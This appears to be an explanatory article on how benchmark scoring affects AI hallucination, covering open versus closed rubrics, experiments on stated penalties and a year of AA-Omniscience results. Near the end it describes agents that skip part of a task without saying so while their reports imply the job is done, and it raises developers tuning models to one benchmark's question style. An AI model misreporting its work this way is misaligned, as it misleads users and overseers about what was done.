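New hallucination tests "have struggled to gain traction", according to Stanford's 2025 AI Index, an annual survey of the field quoted in OpenAI's preprint. An open-rubric version of an established benchmark would keep its questions and reference answers and add a line explaining the scoring. Its zero-penalty version would still report accuracy, so developers could keep the measure they are used to.

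The change looks small but adds work. A multiple-choice test needs a way to abstain, so Mohamadi and colleagues added a fifth option, "I don't know", when they tried stated penalties on two such tests. For programming tasks, someone would have to decide what counts as an abstention. An open rubric also raises running costs because the model has to answer every question again for each penalty, whereas under a closed rubric evaluators can rescore one set of answers at any penalty.

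### The SimpleQA experiment

Kalai and colleagues tested which kind of rubric would encourage a developer to adopt a known remedy for hallucination. They used all 4,326 SimpleQA questions and four leading models of the time: Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. The remedy is a consistency check:

1. The model answers the question twice, independently.
2. The same model reads both answers and judges whether they agree.
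3. If they agree, the system gives the first answer. If they don't, it says "I don't know".

The scores below are averages per question, with a penalty of 0 or 1 for each error.

| Model | Closed, L = 0 | Closed, L = 1 | Open, L = 0 | Open, L = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 | 0.43 | 0.71 | 0.46 |
| with the check | 0.61 | 0.52 | 0.73 | 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.18 |
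| with the check | 0.42 | 0.28 | 0.51 | 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.22 |
| with the check | 0.36 | 0.21 | 0.51 | 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 | 0.07 | 0.46 | 0.14 |
| with the check | 0.34 | 0.14 | 0.47 | 0.17 |

The check lowers every model's ordinary accuracy, shown in the first column, by 3 to 13 percentage points, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would see a loss. The error rate is the first column minus the second. Under the closed rubric, the check reduced errors per hundred questions from about 28 to 9 for Gemini, 44 to 14 for GPT-5, 47 to 15 for Grok and 30 to 20 for Claude.

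The check raised every model's score at all four penalties under open rubrics. Kalai and colleagues conclude that open rubrics consistently encourage developers to adopt the check, while closed-rubric accuracy discourages them.

That conclusion combines two changes, adding a penalty and stating it, and the penalty accounts for most of the effect. At L = 1, all four models also score higher with the check under the closed rubric. Based on the rounded scores, any penalty above about 0.53 would have been enough to produce this result, whether or not the question mentioned it. The two rubrics give different results for the check only at L = 0.

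At L = 0, however, the check works differently. Under the open rubric the model must never abstain, so Kalai and colleagues replaced the third step with a prompt to pick the better of the two answers. The gain of one or two points comes from better selection, and no answer becomes an "I don't know". The result still matters to developers, because a system with the check need not lose accuracy if it can switch to picking an answer on tests that require guessing.

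Stating the penalty also changed the models' behaviour even without any check. At L = 1, Grok's score rose from 0.02 to 0.22 and GPT-5's from 0.05 to 0.18. These models could evidently be more selective than they were by default.

At higher penalties, the models still answered too often. Without the check, all four scored below zero at L = 3 and L = 9, which is worse than always abstaining. A score below zero at L = 3 means that fewer than 75% of the answers a model gave were right, even though it had been instructed to abstain when less than 75% confident. With one exception, the models did abstain more as the stated threshold rose.

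The experiment removes one reason for rejecting a known remedy, and the differences are too large and consistent to be chance. But nobody trained a model or observed a developer's decision, and SimpleQA contains only short factual questions. The remedy also requires extra computing, since the system writes two answers and compares them for every question. Running the whole experiment cost $2,778.56. A company could still reject the remedy because of the extra computing, whichever rubric was used.

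The article lists GPT-5 as one of the models, but *Reproducing the experiments for the paper*, the guide to the experiment's code, lists GPT-5.2. It is therefore unclear which of the two the second pair of rows describes, but the other three pairs show the same pattern.

### Telling a cautious model to guess

An open rubric can also help a model that is cautious by default. In the rerun described earlier, GPT-5-mini had lower accuracy than o4-mini when the question included no rule, but higher accuracy when the question included an instruction to guess.

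Claude Opus 4.5 showed a similar pattern in the main experiment. Its closed-rubric scores imply that it abstained on about a third of the questions, and it trailed Grok 4 by 12 points on accuracy. The gap was 3 points when Claude was told to guess.

So an open rubric with no penalty compares models' knowledge more fairly, because they all guess. It does not make their answers safer, since most of GPT-5-mini's extra guesses were wrong. Users benefit indirectly, because a developer can release a model that abstains by default and still get full credit for its knowledge on an accuracy test.

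### Do models follow the stated number?

An open rubric can reward controlled caution only if models can adjust to the stated penalty. Other experiments have found less adjustment than Kalai and colleagues did.

In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) stated penalties from 0.1 to 100 points and let models answer or abstain. The models, which included GPT-5-mini and Gemini 3 Flash, barely changed how often they abstained. Telling them to use their own confidence to decide made almost no difference.

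Wang and colleagues then had each model report its confidence and applied the correct threshold to that number, instead of letting the model decide whether to answer. On Humanity's Last Exam, with penalties of 10 or more, this raised GPT-5-mini's average score from −0.54 to −0.09, after scaling to allow for the size of the penalty. The model's confidence reports were therefore useful, but it had not acted on them. All ten models in that comparison still scored below zero, the score for abstaining on every question.

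Moon tested the exact wording from the *Nature* experiment on four smaller open models, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, each at three stages of post-training. The table shows their average abstention rate on 500 factual questions, first with the original wording and then with an added sentence that limited the reply to an answer or "I abstain".

| Prompt | No rule | t = 50% | t = 75% | t = 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
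| Original wording | 4% | 24% | 20% | 19% |
| With the added sentence | 54% | 93% | 91% | 92% |

The added sentence had a very large effect, but changing the threshold had almost none. Without the sentence, the models even abstained slightly less at 90% than at 50%, although a higher threshold should make them abstain more. Poor self-knowledge was not the only cause, because even when Moon told the models how likely a proposed answer was to be right, the threshold hardly affected whether they gave it or abstained.

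A high abstention rate on an open-rubric test is therefore weak evidence that a model is following the rule, since it may be responding only to the permission to abstain. Moon recommends reporting how often a model abstains, which questions it declines, and whether its decisions change with the threshold.

These results do not contradict the *Nature* experiment outright. Moon's models were far smaller than the four that Kalai and colleagues used, and several of Wang and colleagues' models were cheaper versions of leading ones. The wording may also matter, because Kalai and colleagues' line states the probability below which the model should abstain, whereas with a bare penalty the model has to work that out. But the evidence that models adjust properly comes from only a few large ones, and those were still overconfident at the higher thresholds.

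### Stating rewards in ordinary prompts

In *I-CALM*, Zong, Li and colleagues (2026) tested stated rewards as a prompting method, without changing any benchmark. Their prompt asks the model for its confidence, announces the points for each outcome, and lists five principles, such as telling the truth and not making assumptions without evidence. In the main version, a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses 1 and an abstention earns 0.4, which puts the confidence threshold for answering at 70%.

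They compared this prompt with a plain question on PopQA, a set of factual questions, many about obscure subjects. The figures below are per hundred questions, calculated from the published rates and rounded.

| Model | Plain question: right | Plain question: wrong | I-CALM: right | I-CALM: wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 45 | 52 | 36 | 20 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 56 | 44 | 48 | 23 |
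| Llama 3 8B | 31 | 66 | 22 | 23 |

For GPT-5 mini, the prompt removed 32 wrong answers and 9 right ones. To check that the model was not abstaining at random, Zong and colleagues asked it for a best guess after each abstention. These guesses were wrong much more often than the answers it gave without abstaining.

The announced points account for part of this. When Zong and colleagues removed only the points from the prompt, GPT-5 mini answered 76% of the questions instead of 56%, and the share of its answers that were wrong rose from 36% to 43%. The request for confidence also had an effect, since the model answered only 25% of the questions without it.

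But GPT-5 mini did not respond to the points as a rational test-taker would. Zong and colleagues used a version of the prompt without the five principles and multiplied one number at a time by 100. The thresholds below are calculated from the points.

| Right / wrong / abstain | Threshold | Errors the model withheld | Share of given answers that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 / −1 / +0.4 | 70% | 48% | 42% |
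| +100 / −1 / +0.4 | 1% | 40% | 45% |
| +1 / −100 / +0.4 | 99% | 47% | 43% |
| +1 / −1 / +40 | Always abstain | 78% | 29% |

Raising the penalty for an error to 100 points had no visible effect, although the model should then have answered only when it was almost certain. Raising the reward for abstaining made it much more cautious. But even when abstaining earned 40 times as much as a right answer, the model still gave two thirds of the right answers it could have given.

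Penalties and credits are mathematically interchangeable, but this model responded to only one of them. Kalai and colleagues report that a small trial with penalties gave similar results to their main experiment with credits, so the difference may depend on the model. Switching a benchmark from one wording to the other could still change a model's score without changing the model's knowledge or the best policy.

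I-CALM also had no consistent advantage over a simple filter that withholds a model's least confident answers. With the same share of questions answered, GPT-5 mini made 18 errors per hundred questions with the filter and 20 with I-CALM. I-CALM did better on the other two models.

### When the user states no penalty

Because users rarely state a penalty or a threshold, Kalai and colleagues concede that closed rubrics are closer to real use.

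Two models could have the same knowledge and follow every stated scoring rule perfectly, yet behave differently when a question states no rule. One might abstain unless it is at least 75% sure, while the other always guesses. On open-rubric benchmarks, which state the penalty in the question, the two would get identical scores at every penalty. Any remaining benchmark that stated no rule and counted only accuracy would favour the model that guesses. Converting every benchmark to open rubrics would therefore remove the pressure to guess by default, but it would not push developers to make models cautious by default.

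The *Nature* results contain a gap of this kind. Grok 4 scored 0.22 with the one-point penalty in the question and 0.02 without it. The lower score is the relevant one for someone who simply asks the question. Moon's small models abstained on 24% of questions when the prompt set a 50% threshold and on 4% when it set none.

A developer can deliberately train a model to abstain only when a question states a rule for doing so. Moon trained OLMo 3 7B to abstain according to stated thresholds of 50% and 90%, and to answer whenever a question stated no rule. Afterwards, the model abstained on nearly every question that stated a 75% threshold, which it had not seen in training. When questions stated no rule, its abstention rate fell by 6.6 percentage points. Moon intended this, wanting to leave ordinary answers alone, but a developer who trained only for open-rubric scores could end up with the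 same kind of model.

The learned caution was also fragile. At a stated threshold of 75%, the trained model answered 1% of the questions. When Moon put "Keep your reply to a few words" before the question, the model answered more than 93%. Training at four thresholds instead of two made the model follow the stated number better, but adding the same sentence still made it go back to answering. Since a harmless request can remove this caution, it is unlikely to hold up across the variety of real conversations.

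Kalai and colleagues argue for open rubrics partly by comparing language models to students, who guess in exams because they know they are being tested and how errors count. According to OpenAI's preprint, people learn the value of admitting uncertainty outside school, whereas language models are always in "test-taking" mode. Exams with negative marking state the rule so that candidates can adjust to it, and an open rubric gives a model the same information. The model could then treat "make your best guess" as a special request and be more careful the rest of the time.

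A student who leaves a question blank to avoid losing a mark has learned something about exams. Admitting ignorance to a patient or client is a separate habit, which people learn from the consequences of bluffing at work. The equivalent for a model would be training or selection on questions that do not look like a test, and open rubrics do not provide that.

A company can partly close the gap by stating the rule for its users. It could add a line about rewards to the system prompt, the company's instructions that a chatbot usually receives before the user's message. I-CALM suggests that this can work without retraining. The company would then choose the threshold, and if its consumer chatbot loses customers by abstaining, the company has a reason to set the threshold low.

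### The case for hidden penalties

A closed test with a penalty directly measures how a model behaves by default. The question looks like one from a user, and the benchmark deducts points for errors afterwards. In the earlier example of 100 questions, a model that always guesses would score −52 at L = 3, while one that answers only when it is at least 95% sure would score 32. The two imaginary models that tie on every open-rubric test would get different scores on this test. A closed test is also cheaper to run.

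The objection that a hidden penalty rewards whichever level of caution its designers had in mind is less serious when the rule is public. Developers can read the benchmark's documentation and train for its penalty even if the model never sees it, just as they now train for accuracy. The model then applies the same default threshold in every conversation. That may be acceptable for a general chatbot, which needs some default anyway, and a published penalty would at least make the choice explicit.

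A single default penalty cannot suit both trivial and serious errors. Kalai and colleagues suggest that closed tests, which don't state the penalty, could vary it by context to measure whether a model can judge how serious an error would be. Horokh and Rizzo give an example from Kalai's lecture. A wrong birthday usually does little harm, but it could do a great deal if a hospital needs the date to confirm a patient's treatment. A benchmark could ask for the same birthday in both settings and deduct more for an error in the second. Its designers would have to put a number on the harm in each case, which Kalai and colleagues acknowledge is difficult. An open rubric avoids this difficulty by stating the penalty in the question.

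## What has happened since benchmarks began to penalise wrong answers

In November 2025, two months after OpenAI's preprint appeared, the testing firm Artificial Analysis launched AA-Omniscience, a benchmark that takes off points for wrong answers. Developers have released several generations of models since then. Their results are a rough test of the claim that scoring makes hallucination persist, but the test is uncontrolled because much else about the models changed too.

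Scores have risen a great deal. Artificial Analysis reported that only three leading models scored above zero when the test launched, and the best of them, Claude 4.1 Opus, scored 4.8 on a scale from −100 to 100. By the end of October 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had scored 54 on a revised version of the test. Whether the penalty contributed to this rise depends on how and when the models improved.

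### How AA-Omniscience counts errors

The original test had 6,000 short questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software engineering. A grading model marks each response as correct, incorrect, partial or not attempted. The net score is right answers minus wrong answers per hundred questions, so the error penalty is 1 and the confidence threshold is 50%. Under Artificial Analysis's current rules, models answer without tools, so better web search cannot explain a better score.

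Artificial Analysis also publishes a "hallucination rate", which is easy to misread:

hallucination rate = wrong answers / (wrong answers + partial answers + abstentions)

The hallucination rate's denominator leaves out every question the model got right. A model with 90 right answers and 10 wrong ones therefore has a rate of 100%, while one with 10 right, 45 wrong and 45 abstentions has a rate of 50%. Multiplying the rate by the share of questions the model did not get right gives the number of errors per hundred questions.

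When OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in April 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) measured its accuracy at 57%, the highest of any model, and its hallucination rate at 86%. That rate covers only the questions a model fails to answer correctly, and is the share it answers wrongly instead of abstaining. GPT-5.5 failed on 43 questions in every hundred, answering about 37 wrongly and abstaining on about 6. GPT-5, released eight months earlier, had a lower hallucination rate, 82%, but gave about 49 wrong answers per hundred questions. GPT-5.5 gave fewer wrong answers because it answered more questions correctly, even though it was slightly less likely to abstain on the rest.

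The number of errors per hundred questions measures how many false answers a user would see, while the hallucination rate measures how cautious a model is when it doesn't know the answer.

### A year of results

The table covers the main models of three large developers and of Z AI, a Chinese company that publishes its models' weights. All figures are for the original version of the test. Most of the accuracy figures and hallucination rates come from a listing that Artificial Analysis published in early 2026, and the later ones come from its April and August listings and its articles on new models. The error and abstention figures, and the accuracy of Claude Opus 4.7, are calculated from these. Abstentions include partial answers, and some rows do not add up to 100 because of rounding.

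| Model | Released | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Hallucination rate | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **OpenAI** | | | | | | |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 41 | 49 | 11 | 82% | −8 |
| GPT-5.1 | November 2025 | 38 | 32 | 30 | 51% | 6 |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 44 | 45 | 11 | 80% | −1 |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 57 | 37 | 6 | 86% | 20 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 63 | 19 | 18 | 51% | 43 |
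| **Anthropic** | | | | | | |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 46 | 32 | 22 | 60% | 13 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 46 | 33 | 21 | 61% | 14 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | April 2026 | 46 | 20 | 35 | 36% | 26 |
| Claude Opus 5 | by August 2026 | 61 | 24 | 15 | 62% | 37 |
| **Google** | | | | | | |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | June 2025 | 39 | 53 | 8 | 87% | −14 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | 56 | 40 | 4 | 91% | 16 |
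| Gemini 3.1 Pro | February 2026 | 55 | 22 | 22 | 50% | 33 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | September 2026 | 50 | 8 | 42 | 15% | 42 |
| **Z AI** | | | | | | |
| GLM-4.6 | September 2025 | 27 | 69 | 4 | 95% | −42 |
| GLM-4.7 | December 2025 | 29 | 64 | 7 | 90% | −35 |
| GLM-5 | February 2026 | 27 | 25 | 48 | 34% | 2 |

Anthropic's series starts with Opus 4.5 because the figure for its predecessor, Claude 4.1 Opus, looks like a display error. The early 2026 listing shows a hallucination rate of 0% for that model. With a net score near 4.8, that would mean it got fewer than 5% of the questions right and abstained on all the rest.

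Errors fell overall in all four series, but not with every release. OpenAI's errors rose by 13 per hundred between GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, and Anthropic's rose slightly between Opus 4.7 and Opus 5.

### More knowledge or more abstention

When errors fall, right answers or abstentions must rise. For every fall in errors, the next table shows the change in right answers and the change in abstentions. The three changes in each row add up to zero, apart from rounding.

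| Step | Change in errors | Change in right answers | Change in abstentions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 to GPT-5.1 | −17 | −3 | +20 |
| GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.5 | −8 | +13 | −5 |
| GPT-5.5 to GPT-6 Astra | −18 | +6 | +12 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 to 4.7 | −13 | −1 | +14 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro to 3 Pro | −13 | +17 | −4 |
| Gemini 3 Pro to 3.1 Pro | −18 | −1 | +18 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro to 4 Argon | −15 | −5 | +20 |
| GLM-4.6 to GLM-4.7 | −5 | +2 | +3 |
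| GLM-4.7 to GLM-5 | −39 | −2 | +41 |

Most of the large falls in hallucination came from abstention. In three cases (Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GLM-5), accuracy barely changed, as one would expect if a developer had taught a model with much the same knowledge to abstain more. The abstentions were also selective. Fewer than a third of GLM-4.7's answers were right. Withholding 41 of them at random would have removed about 13 right answers, whereas GLM-5 gave only 2 fewer right answers than GLM-4.7.

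Over the whole period, OpenAI and Google reduced errors in different ways. From GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra, errors fell by 30 per hundred questions, and about three quarters of the fall came from more right answers. From Gemini 2.5 Pro to Gemini 4 Argon, errors fell by 46 per hundred, and about three quarters of that came from more abstentions.

This split is only a way of accounting for the results, and it understates some models' knowledge. When a model stops guessing, it also loses some correct answers, so Argon's lower accuracy doesn't show that it has less knowledge than Gemini 3.1 Pro.

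These two approaches get nearly the same net score. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) reports 42 for Argon and 43 for GPT-6 Astra, although Astra got 13 more questions right per hundred and about 11 more wrong. With a penalty of 3 points per wrong answer instead of 1, Argon would score about 28 and Astra about 6. A developer can therefore do well on this benchmark by adding knowledge and leaving its model fairly likely to guess, as Anthropic did with Opus 5.

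### The revised test and the 4.2% figure

In October 2026 Artificial Analysis replaced the test with version 1.1, which has 3,000 questions. The firm removed questions that had become too easy and those it had made public, corrected ambiguous or faulty ones, and added new ones. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that net scores averaged 2 points lower on the new version, and it warns against directly comparing scores from the two versions.

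The version of a test can matter a lot. Argon's hallucination rate was 15% on the old test and 4% on the new one, while GPT-6 Astra's only fell from 51% to 50%. Faulty questions are one possible reason. If a few questions in every hundred had a wrong reference answer, they could account for most of a very cautious model's 8 errors but only a small part of Astra's 19. Google could also have changed Argon between the two tests.

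The table gives results on version 1.1. Claude Opus 5.5's accuracy and Claude Fable 5.1's errors are calculated from their net scores.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Hallucination rate | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48 | 2 | 50 | 4% | 46 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58 | 5 | 37 | 11% | 54 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 65 | 17 | 17 | 50% | 48 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68 | 22 | 10 | 69% | 46 |

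On 13 November, Voss reported that Gemini 4 Carbon hallucinated 4.2% of the time on this test, the lowest rate among models that got at least 45% of the questions right. But two weeks earlier, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) had given Carbon a rate of 11% and Argon the lowest rate, 4%. Voss's figure is therefore probably Argon's, unless a later run changed Carbon's result. In either case, the rate is a share of the questions a model missed, not of all questions. Carbon missed 42 in every hundred, so a rate of 4.2% gives fewer than two false answers per hundred questions, and a rate of 11% gives about five.

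Carbon improved on Argon in a different way from most of the models above. Per hundred questions, it abstained on about 12 fewer and got 10 more right, with only 2 or 3 more wrong. That is better than giving up right answers to make fewer errors.

### Does the penalty count in the headline ranking?

Kalai and colleagues expected a separate hallucination test to do little while the scores that developers compete on did not penalise errors. But when Artificial Analysis launched version 4 of its headline ranking, the Intelligence Index, in January 2026, it included AA-Omniscience in the score. In version 5, from October 2026, the test makes up 15% of the index, with 10% for accuracy and 5% for the hallucination rate subtracted from 100%.

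Accuracy has twice the weight, which seems to favour guessing. But the hallucination rate moves quickly, because its denominator contains only the questions a model missed. Let a be the share of questions the model gets right and h its hallucination rate, both as fractions. Suppose the model replaces an abstention with an answer that has a probability p of being right. Per question, the accuracy part of the index gains 10p, and the hallucination part loses

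5 × (1 − p + hp) / (1 − a)

The extra answer therefore raises the index only if

p > 1/(3 − 2a − h)

The threshold is 50% for Argon, 58% for Carbon and about 84% for Opus 5.5. So to do best on this part of the index, a model needs to be at least as cautious as it would be to maximise its net score, and often more cautious.

The formula has an odd result for Fable 5.1, whose threshold is slightly above 100%. Suppose it answered one more question per hundred and got it right. Its 22 errors would then be out of 31 questions it didn't answer correctly instead of 32, raising its hallucination rate from 69% to 71%. That increase would roughly cancel the gain in accuracy, so the model would get no credit for the extra right answer, whereas a net score would reward it.

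The penalty has already affected which model ranks first. Carbon took first place in the index on 28 October with 59 points, one more than Opus 5.5. If its hallucination rate had been 50%, like Opus 5.5's, it would have scored about 2 points lower and lost the lead. Guessing might have gained it a few more right answers, but each extra right answer per hundred questions adds only a tenth of a point.

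Carbon soon lost its lead. By 17 November, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra had both passed it, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). They also had the highest and second-highest accuracy on AA-Omniscience. A cautious model gains a couple of points on the Intelligence Index, but a more capable one can gain more than that on the index's other eight tests.

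### Long answers, conversations and agent work

AA-Omniscience grades one short answer at a time. People also use chatbots to write reports, answer questions over several turns and carry out tasks as agents. A model trained or chosen for caution on short questions may not be cautious in these other uses.

*HalluHard* (2026) tests models in conversations that start from 950 questions about law, research, medicine and coding. Each question is followed by others, so an early mistake can spread to later answers. A claim counts as a hallucination if the cited reference fails or if the source does not support what the model wrote. Claude Opus 4.5 hallucinated in about 60% of cases without web search and in more than 30% with it.

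Opus 4.5 also has a hallucination rate of 60% on AA-Omniscience, but the match is a coincidence. On that benchmark, the model gave wrong answers to 60% of the questions it did not answer correctly, or 32 of every hundred questions overall. *HalluHard* uses harder questions and judges the claims in a longer answer, so comparing the two figures cannot show whether the model's caution carried over. *HalluHard* found that search roughly halved a leading model's hallucination but still left a great deal of it. The rate also depended on the model's capacity, how much it reasoned and how far the conversation had gone.

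A better test of whether caution carries over from short answers to conversations would compare models that differ mainly in caution, such as Gemini 3 Pro and 3.1 Pro or GLM-4.7 and GLM-5, on the same conversations. If the more cautious model in each pair also made far fewer false claims, that would show that caution does carry over.

*HalluWorld* (2026) allows a weaker comparison across time. It checks models' statements against an artificial world whose facts are fully known. On its hardest grid tasks, OpenAI's o3 hallucinated 15.5% of the time on average and GPT-5.5, released a year later, 17.1%. On AA-Omniscience, o3 gave about 54 wrong answers per hundred questions and GPT-5.5 about 37. So GPT-5.5's better recall of facts brought no improvement on the grid tasks. But the difference on those tasks is small, and GPT-5.5 is a poor example of a more cautious model, since its gains on short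 questions came entirely from knowing more.

Agents can also mislead users by leaving things out. For example, an agent that cannot find a file it needs might skip that part of the job without saying so. Its report may contain no false sentence, so a grader looking for wrong answers would find nothing to penalise, but the user would wrongly believe that the agent had finished the job as asked. This omission is the agent's version of failing to say "I don't know", and scores on short questions do not measure it.

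The rest of the index gives little reason to fix this. Terminal-Bench 4.0, for example, gives no credit for honestly reporting failure. AutomationBench-AA, which has agents operate simulated business software, comes closer to penalising errors. An agent gets credit for each objective it completes but loses all credit if it breaks a rule. It can therefore score higher by stopping before a risky step, though it earns nothing for explaining why it stopped.

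Harvey LAB-AA, a legal benchmark described on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* page as one of the firm's other tests, shows how a penalty could work for long documents. Judges check each piece of legal work against its source documents, and work that meets every requirement still gets no credit if it contains a material hallucination. A model therefore does better to leave out a claim it cannot support, unless the task requires that claim. But refusing the whole task also scores zero, and Harvey LAB-AA is not part of the headline index.

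### Did the penalty cause the change?

The timing gives the scoring explanation some support. AA-Omniscience joined the headline index in January 2026. Gemini 3.1 Pro and GLM-5, released in February, were both far more cautious than their predecessors, and Opus 4.7, from a third developer, was also more cautious when it followed in April.

The most striking case is Gemini 4 Argon, which was 5 points less accurate than Gemini 3.1 Pro, so a ranking by accuracy would have placed Google's new flagship below the older model. Artificial Analysis put it 23 points above Gemini 3.1 Pro on its index and attributed the gains to fewer hallucinations and stronger agent work. This is how Kalai and colleagues' proposal should work: a cautious model gets credit that it would not get for accuracy alone. It is unknown whether Google made Argon cautious for that reason. Google offered Argon and Carbon only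 to selected users when Artificial Analysis tested them, so the results don't show that the public would accept models that abstain so often.

Other models fit the explanation badly. GPT-5.1 gave 17 fewer wrong answers per hundred questions than GPT-5, but OpenAI had released it before AA-Omniscience appeared. OpenAI's next two models in the table came out after the benchmark and guessed more. GPT-5.5 abstained on only 14% of the questions it failed to answer correctly, although the headline index had included the benchmark for three months. At MiniMax, another Chinese developer, the hallucination rate rose from 67% for M2.1 to 89% for M2.5, released in February 2026, and wrong answers rose from about 53 to 66 per hundred questions.

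Anthropic's models were most cautious before anyone published a net score for them, and later models guessed more despite the penalty for wrong answers. Claude 4 Sonnet, from May 2025, abstained on about 71% of the questions it did not answer correctly when it used written reasoning. Opus 5 abstained on about 38%, but its net score was much better because it answered 61% of all questions correctly, compared with 22% for Claude 4 Sonnet.

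Several other things changed at the same time:

- Models became more knowledgeable. This accounts for most of OpenAI's fall in errors and would have raised scores under any rule.
- Companies may have made honesty a higher priority for their own reasons. OpenAI's researchers published the argument against guessing before AA-Omniscience existed.
- Web search improved what users get from chatbots. It cannot explain the AA-Omniscience results, but it would confuse any attempt to see the effect of scoring in ordinary use.
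- Artificial Analysis changed the test in October 2026, so the latest figures do not continue the earlier series.
- The amount of reasoning varied. At its highest setting, GPT-5.2 had a hallucination rate of 80%, but at the medium setting it was 61%. Part of the apparent jump from GPT-5.1, which Artificial Analysis tested at a lower maximum, may come from this difference.

Developers could also have trained models to do well on this particular kind of question. There is no sign that the models memorised the published questions. Across 86 models, net scores on the public and private questions of version 1.1 were almost perfectly correlated, with an average difference of 0.2 points. But a model that had learned to abstain on any short, obscure factual question would do equally well on both sets.

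Evidence on whether caution carries over to other tasks can therefore help identify its cause. If companies had come to value honesty more, models should have become more cautious in conversations and agent work as well as on short questions. If the penalty was responsible, they should have become more cautious mainly where errors lose points. The results from *HalluHard* and *HalluWorld* are too limited to distinguish between these patterns. The more closely the gains follow the penalty, the stronger the case that scoring works, but the less it helps with anything the scores leave out.

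A change in the index itself would be more informative than another year of rising scores. If Artificial Analysis doubled the weight of the hallucination rate, and only the developers that advertise the index made their next models more cautious, that would be good evidence that scoring affects caution. So would a fall in caution after the firm dropped the penalty. Google's models currently abstain on most of the questions they don't answer correctly, while OpenAI's and Anthropic's abstain on about half or less. If these differences persisted after such a change, the developers' own priorities would be the more likely cause.
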